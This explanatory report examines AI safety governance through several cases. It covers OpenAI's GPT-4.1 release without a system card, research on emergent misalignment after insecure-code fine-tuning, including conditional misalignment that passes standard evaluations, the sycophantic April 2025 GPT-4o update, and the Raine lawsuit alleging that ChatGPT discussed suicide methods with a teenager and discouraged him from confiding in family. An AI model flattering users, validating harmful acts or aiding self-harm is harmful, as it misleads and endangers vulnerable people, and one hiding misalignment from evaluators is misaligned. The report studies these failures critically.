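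A competitor produced these results, often giving the model instructions that encouraged misuse, and OpenAI had relaxed some of the filters around the model for the exercise. Bowman and colleagues regard the absolute scores as meaningless and warn that many of the findings may not apply to ChatGPT. They were concerned about misuse and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. They were not acutely worried that any of the models would commit serious sabotage or escape control, which fits OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a catastrophic danger.

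Fine-tuning exposed a stranger weakness in GPT-4.1. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give violent or illegal advice in answer to harmless questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o's rate of such answers rose from 0% to about 20% after the training. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

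The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. Models that the researchers trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models whose training examples included a user asking for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the main comparison. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour:

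| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the two models were nearly indistinguishable on this test. A system card that reported only those results would not have shown businesses that GPT-4.1 was the riskier one to fine-tune.

Few businesses would deliberately train a model on 6,000 pieces of flawed code, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar effect in GPT-4o models trained on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. These training sets were artificial, however, and the effect differs greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites earlier work that found no effect in one Qwen model, and its own experiments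 suggest that alignment declines more in models that were better aligned to begin with.

Testing after fine-tuning can miss the problem too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary harmless examples. The models passed the standard evaluation but gave misaligned answers when the instructions presented them as coding assistants, and did so more often as the share of insecure code grew. The pattern held for GPT-4.1.

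### Persuasion leaves the framework

In the update of 15 April 2025, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a potential source of severe harm. The beta version of the framework had covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Under its rules, OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, so it could in principle have withheld a model for being too good at manipulating people.

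OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion risks to three safeguards outside the framework. The Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate misuse, including influence operations, after release. In a February 2025 account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) describes platform safety teams that define usage policies, monitor the models in use, act against violations and report what they learn to the company's safety team.

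Critics told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the change. It seemed reasonable to him to deal with persuasion through terms of service, because he considered it hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

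The defence is strong for severe-harm thresholds. A chatbot can use the same skill to recruit someone into a conspiracy theory or to talk them out of one, and researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots were effective at the latter. A single persuasion score would not distinguish the two. But if the harm shows up mostly in use, OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring after release, and its framework sets no threshold at which the findings would oblige it to withdraw or retrain a model. The restrictions on campaigning also apply to customers, not to OpenAI itself as the old rule did.

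### The White House commitments

A set of promises that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023 offers the best evidence on whether such voluntary undertakings work. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for weaknesses
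- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- to reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety
- to do research on risks to society, and to empower their trust and safety teams
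- to use AI on major social problems

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, in which it included GPT-4. GPT-4.1 probably exceeded the 2023 frontier, so if that remained the threshold, OpenAI had promised a public report on it. But if the threshold rose with each new release, as OpenAI's reply to CyberScoop implies, GPT-4.1 probably did not exceed it. The White House set up no procedure to settle such questions or to check whether anyone complied.

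In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company received a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

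The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. The weakest commitment was the protection of model weights, for which the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none exceeded two thirds, which limits the average to at most 20.8%.

For models that pose little catastrophic risk, other results matter more. Only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering trust and safety teams. OpenAI missed that point and the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Although OpenAI had the best score, it had not adequately published some of the information that a hospital or bank most needs.

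A company with a low score may still have kept its word, since companies may do work that they never describe in public and have good reason to keep some security measures secret. High scores may also reflect what companies were already doing before they made the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

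### The case for formal commitments

A formal commitment is a written public promise that is specific enough for outsiders to check. One argument for making such promises about less dangerous models is that developers may rate a model's risk wrongly. GPT-4.1 better illustrates that a correctly rated model can still have other safety problems, since none of the tests above suggests that it could have caused a catastrophe. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could both be well below the threshold for catastrophic risk while one was much more likely than the other to become misaligned after fine-tuning. The first results on emergent misalignment had appeared in February 2025, and Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, described the stronger effect in GPT-4.1 only nine days after its release. OpenAI could have run the same experiment before releasing the model.

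This case supports the argument that outsiders can check a promise, provided the promise is precise. Reporters noticed the missing card within a day because OpenAI usually published one. They could not establish that the company had broken a rule, because nobody had defined "frontier". Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty and name vague wording as a main source of their disagreements over scores. A promise to publish test results on release day for every model OpenAI sells would have left much less to dispute.

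Supporters also fear that companies will cut corners if their rivals do. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions, including the announcement, do not apply to models below High, and the public learned of the GPT-4.1 decision from a statement to a reporter. A joint promise might ease the pressure on each company, but the White House commitments were one, and the signatories' scores still ranged from 13% to 83%.

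Finally, a company that reports on ordinary models will have the staff and procedures ready when it builds more dangerous ones. OpenAI's later practice suggests that this is feasible. For the incremental update GPT-5.1, it published an addendum to its GPT-5 card with results from new tests for signs of psychosis or mania and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed several addenda for updates to its GPT-6 models. OpenAI did this without firmly promising to cover every release, so a company can evidently build a routine without formal commitments, though they would make the routine harder to abandon quietly. Anthropic dropped its written baseline in 2026 and continued much of the work, but customers can no longer hold it to that baseline.

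### The case against

The evidence does not suggest that cost is what keeps companies from reporting. Apple, which scored lowest, could have afforded to publish far more, and Costa and Vicente's comparison needed only 240 answers from each version of a model. Still, opponents of formal commitments worry about the cost to small developers, since an extensive system card takes expert staff that a start-up with ten employees may not have. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role, so that a firm that mostly builds on other people's models does not have to promise to guard weights it does not own. The EU legally requires some documentation.

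Rigidity is a more serious problem. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to publish a fixed set of tests, it might now be reporting scores of 99% on questions that no longer distinguish between models, and the set would have lacked tests for emotional dependence. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning fixed lists of controls for its future models. A developer can avoid most of this problem by promising to publish its current safety tests and explain any changes to them.

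The White House scores include some box-ticking. All 16 companies received a point for joining a forum for sharing information, although Wang and colleagues could not tell whether anyone shared information about risks there. The highest-scoring commitment, on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no such models satisfied it automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A system card for GPT-4.1 could also have been a box-ticking exercise. If OpenAI had copied the format of the refusal tests from the GPT-4.5 card, the new card would have given businesses useful scores but would probably have missed the failures SplxAI found with old instructions and the effects of fine-tuning.

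Safety teams also have limited time, and work on a chatbot's financial advice takes time away from work on biological weapons. This is a good argument against promising elaborate new research on every minor model, but a weaker one against publishing results that a company already has. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI described the hub's evaluations as ones it already used internally when deciding whether to deploy a model. If it ran them on GPT-4.1 before April, it could have published the scores at launch with little more work than making a web page. If it did not run them, its customers had even more reason to want to know that.

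## GPT-4o in April 2025: a flattering update and its withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their ideas so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk did not cover this kind of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated the original model low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium, the highest level OpenAI allowed for release. The persuasion tests measured changes in political opinion. GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, although they did better in three of twelve comparisons. By the time of the update, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its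 framework.

OpenAI had also seen early signs of attachment in some testers, who spoke to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it, for instance by saying "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases looked benign and planned to study emotional reliance further, but it had not given this risk a rating or a threshold.

### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as it should. To limit the damage, late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

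According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and the company gave no estimate of how many the update had harmed.

In a short explanation published on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not reveal until 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that some of its own testers had had doubts before the launch. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, called the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. No rule required OpenAI to publish either account, and the public learned of the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

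### How approval became a training target

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did in the second stage of Constitutional AI, to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

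The company decides how much each signal counts. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may like an answer because it is right or because it is flattering. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* explains sycophancy similarly: a model can appear more helpful by assuming that the user is right. It cites research in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

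OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The company considers two changes: giving the thumbs signal 30% of the total weight, and an unrelated change that adds 0.08 to the score of any flattering answer.

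| Training set-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal at 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated change only | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Both changes | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The frank answer scores higher if the company makes either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher if it makes both. Training repeats the comparison many times, so even this small advantage can lead the model to flatter regularly. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

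### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs safety tests and offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions). Experienced staff also talk to the model. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as someone asking for advice about her savings. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and usage patterns, which were much the same kind of evidence that had distorted the training. Users who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in the test too, so a good result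 could not show that the training signal was sound.

The staff who talked to the model had a better chance of noticing the sycophancy. OpenAI had not asked them to look for it specifically, but some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company weighed their doubts against the positive numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

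Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. A company that delayed every release because a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and could have built a test for it before April.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to:

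- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates before the general release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can easily check the last promise by reading the release notes. The promise to block launches is much harder to check because OpenAI set no score at which sycophancy would stop a release. If the company launched another model despite its testers' doubts, it could say it had considered those doubts and found them unconvincing, and the public might never hear of them. Publishing a sycophancy score for every update, with a limit set in advance, would be a firmer commitment, though testers would still have to look for faults that the score misses.

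OpenAI did publish sycophancy results for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a site that collects test results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its "thinking" version. Lower scores are better, so this is a reduction of about two thirds or more, though it applies only to the conversations in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

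### Measuring sycophancy

A low score also depends on what the test counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticises the field for not studying how people perceive the answers. Many tests check whether a model accepts a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France, but personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against.

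Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her co-authors therefore measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user. For example, when a user writes that she did something wrong, the model may tell her that she did what was right for her. The work appeared first as a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and then in *Science* with an additional experiment (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

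They gave 11 models three sets of prompts and calculated what share of the answers that took an explicit position on the user's action endorsed it. In the first set, 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a position.

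The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the Reddit posts, in which a visitor to a park without bins had left their rubbish hanging on a tree and asked whether this was wrong. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up and blamed the park for not providing bins.

For the general requests, a typical model took an explicit position in only 885 of 3,027 cases, although the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in various ways. The 51% for the Reddit posts is less striking than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and a random choice would have sided with the author half the time.

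Another test, ELEPHANT, gives better evidence that models favour whoever is asking. *When the market asks no price* reports that models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing.

Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, questioned the human comparison in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, arguing that online comments may not reflect real social interactions, in which people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. The team had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral, and it got similar results with paid online workers. Friends might well flatter as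 much as a chatbot does, but people with no stake are still a suitable comparison for users who want an outside opinion.

The 11 models included GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the flattering update. The Decoder reports that even the least sycophantic model endorsed users far more often than humans did. So withdrawing the April update removed an extreme case of sycophancy but not the underlying tendency.

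### What flattery does to people

Cheng and her colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. They preregistered all three, recording their plans in advance. Two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, had appeared in the preprint.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit. Reddit users had blamed the poster in each, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an AI-written reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

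In the third experiment, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, and the table gives the difference between the flattering and disapproving conditions.

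| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varied author | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

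A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgements, so a developer can't solve the problem just by making a chatbot sound colder. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply didn't protect them either. They trusted it less than a reply labelled as human-written, but it influenced them just as much.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people more apologetic. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they do not show whether anyone damaged a friendship. The most realistic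 experiment had the smallest effects, but a difference of half a point after one short conversation could still matter for people who ask a chatbot for advice every week.

### Why satisfaction is a poor safety measure

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the flattering chatbot more. In the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the same source again.

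One likely reason is that people enjoy hearing that they are fair and decent. Another is that they may not realise they are being flattered. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw the source as more objective were more strongly affected by its flattery. Users who think they have received an impartial verdict have no reason to discount the praise.

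User ratings are still a good way to find failures that annoy people, such as needless refusals or broken code. They are misleading when people like the harmful answer, because the ratings then rise as the harm increases. People outside the conversation, such as the person who never receives an apology, can't rate the answer at all. Time spent in the app is also misleading when people like the harmful answer. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions was correlated with longer conversations, though this does not prove that the endorsement kept people talking.

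In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users later regret following bad advice, but not if they never learn it was bad. A developer also needs tests in which independent people judge the answers, including cases where the user is right. Without those cases, it could lower its sycophancy score by training a model to disagree with everyone, much as a model that refuses every request scores perfectly on harmful ones. Meng warned that reducing sycophancy could also make chatbots seem less empathetic, which may matter a lot to someone who is lonely or grieving.

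### Retiring a model that people depended on

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that users objected strongly and that some had become attached to the model. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers, some of whom had told the company that they needed more time to move creative and other work to a new model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

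On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The share was probably higher among subscribers, if they were still the only ones who could select the model.

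OpenAI did not give sycophancy as a reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame the model's agreeableness for harm to users. OpenAI also left the model available through the API, so other companies could continue to build products on it. It probably would have ended API access too if it had thought GPT-4o was too flattering to be safe.

The case for retiring GPT-4o is stronger than it may seem from the protest. If flattery helped create users' attachment to the model, their wish to keep it is weak evidence that it was good for them, just as a thumbs-up is weak evidence of good advice. A company also can't be expected to run every old model forever.

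On the other hand, adults are generally free to keep habits that others consider unwise, and many subscribers may have just liked the way GPT-4o wrote. Losing a daily confidant can also hurt, however the attachment began. OpenAI designed the model's personality, had noticed signs of attachment in 2024 and charged people for access after August 2025. It therefore owed them enough notice before withdrawing the model, and some help for anyone in distress. The April update was easier to withdraw because people had used it for only a few days.

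OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users, but gave them just 15 days' notice. Business, enterprise and education customers, however, could use the model in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

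## ChatGPT and self-harm: the safeguards and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that the chatbot gave their son information about suicide methods and drew him away from people who could have helped him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

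Adam used GPT-4o and died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made it flattering, so the case concerns the model's normal behaviour. OpenAI's medium rating for catastrophic risk did not take into account how the model behaved with suicidal users.

### What the parents allege

According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They allege that the chatbot sometimes suggested crisis services but went on discussing methods, accepted innocent explanations for his questions and advised him against opening up to his mother. They say he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with it by March 2025.

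The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, a set of safety classifiers that score messages and images, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had also stored his age. The parents say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it could do so and could send flagged messages to human reviewers.

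A single flag is weak evidence of risk, but few users would set off 20 a week while telling a chatbot that they were 16 and in distress unless they were at risk. To notice this pattern, a developer has to add up the flags on each account and pass the worst cases to a person. Scoring each item alone can miss the danger. Adam's parents say the classifier gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of 0%, although the previous months of conversation made its meaning plain.

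### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's further argument in the filing that Adam's own "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

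Both sides could be right about what the messages contain, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous answers. The number of referrals is therefore poor evidence about the worst answers. Adam's history supports OpenAI's case better, because it suggests that he might have been in danger without ChatGPT. But if he described that history to the chatbot, OpenAI's systems also had unusually clear information that he was at risk.

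### How product-liability law applies

The Raines rely mainly on product liability, the part of the law that holds manufacturers responsible for injuries their products cause. The table sets out the main claims in the original complaint. The family has since filed a *First Amended Complaint*.

| Element | What the family has to prove | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits | GPT-4o became a minor's confidant and then encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI could have used a safer design |
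| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a danger that it knew about or could have known about | OpenAI did not warn parents about emotional dependence or the limits of its safeguards |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch before a Google event |
| Causation, which every claim requires | The defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm | Adam died after following information that ChatGPT had given him |

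The Raines bring the design and warning claims under both strict liability and negligence. For strict liability, they have to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone at OpenAI was careless. For negligence, they have to prove carelessness, so the company's decisions before the launch matter much more.

The family argues that a safer design was possible because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and OpenAI could have blocked conversations about suicide in the same way. They want the court to order OpenAI to end these conversations automatically when a user discusses methods. The comparison is a persuasive argument for refusing to give information about methods, but a weaker one for ending the conversation. A user who can't get the text of a novel loses little, but someone who has just disclosed a suicidal thought may feel rejected if the conversation ends,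 or may move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. A better design would probably refuse the dangerous request, continue the conversation and try to bring in another person.

The family also blames OpenAI's Model Spec for giving GPT-4o contradictory instructions. They say it told the model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume the best about users and not ask them to clarify their intentions. A model that assumes the best too readily will accept almost any excuse a user gives for asking about self-harm.

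The warning claim could succeed even if a jury found nothing wrong with the design. The parents argue that an adequate warning would have let them prevent or monitor their son's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI can reply that it required minors to have a parent's consent to use the product. But a parent who agrees to a child using ChatGPT for homework has not been told about the risk of emotional dependence.

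Causation will probably be the hardest part of the case. A substantial factor does not have to be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically defeat the claim. But a jury would still have to decide whether he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. The misuse argument depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. On this point, the parents quote Altman, who said that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach".

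Before the lawsuits reach a jury, a court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", and product-liability law traditionally does not cover services. The article regards this question as decisive, but it would be decisive only for strict liability, because an ordinary negligence claim does not require a product. In a case against Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. That case also involved a dispute over whether chatbot output is protected speech.

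### The safeguards in ChatGPT

OpenAI published a post on its mental-health safeguards, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the Raines sued. Over the next year, it strengthened some safeguards and added others.

The oldest safeguard is the crisis referral. When a user mentions suicide, ChatGPT is supposed to respond with sympathy and suggest a service such as 988, the 24-hour US crisis line. The company doesn't have to be sure the user is in danger, because an unnecessary referral does little harm. But a person in crisis still has to call or text the line, and someone who has seen the same advice dozens of times may stop reading it.

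In September 2025 OpenAI announced that its router, the software that chooses a model for each message, would send messages with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to take account of earlier messages and safety rules. Routing can't help if the router fails to detect the distress, which may happen when a teenager asks a calm, practical question.

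OpenAI introduced parental controls in the same month. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory. If the company detects signs that the teenager may be in acute distress, it can alert the parent. These controls protect only teenagers with linked accounts, and the parents of many of those most at risk may not know that their children use a chatbot.

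Break reminders are the weakest of these measures. During long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break, but the user can dismiss the suggestion. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but probably not someone who regards the chatbot as their only confidant.

In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) says the new version links a parent's account to a child's. It also reports Oregon's allegations that teenagers can easily get round the safeguards and that the product did not alert parents when young users asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The protections also depend on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers, a problem of age assurance.

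The Raines want a stricter rule that would require OpenAI to alert parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Some parents would then find out in time to help. But some teenagers would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew about the rule, and a few are in danger partly because of a parent. Alerting parents only in cases of acute distress avoids some of these problems, but outsiders can judge that approach only if OpenAI publishes how it defines acute distress and how often it misses a case.

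### Why protection weakens in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules after many more messages.

There are several likely reasons. Developers have traditionally trained and tested refusals on many short exchanges, so a conversation with hundreds of messages is unlike most of the model's training data. A language model also bases each new answer on the conversation so far. If the earlier messages are intimate and the model has already made concessions, another concession fits the pattern better than a sudden refusal. Finally, a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it may fail to account for a disclosure the user made weeks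 earlier.

Even a safeguard that never weakened would be more likely to fail at least once as a user sent more risky messages. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of risky messages and its failures are independent. Someone who sends one risky message has a 1% chance of receiving an unsafe answer, but someone who sends 377, the number of Adam's messages that the system allegedly flagged, has about a 98% chance of receiving at least one. At 99.9% reliability, the chance is still about 31%. Real failures tend to cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a score that looks excellent for a single answer may still be inadequate for a daily user.

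OpenAI's own tests also suggest that GPT-4o's safeguards were weaker in longer conversations. The Raines cite GPT-5's system card, published in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test consisted of a single prompt. On a newer test with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%. The Raines conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts and so had hidden the danger. The lower score shows that the single-prompt test was not enough, but it does not prove that length alone caused the fall, because the newer test may also have contained harder requests.

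### How many users are at risk

On 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

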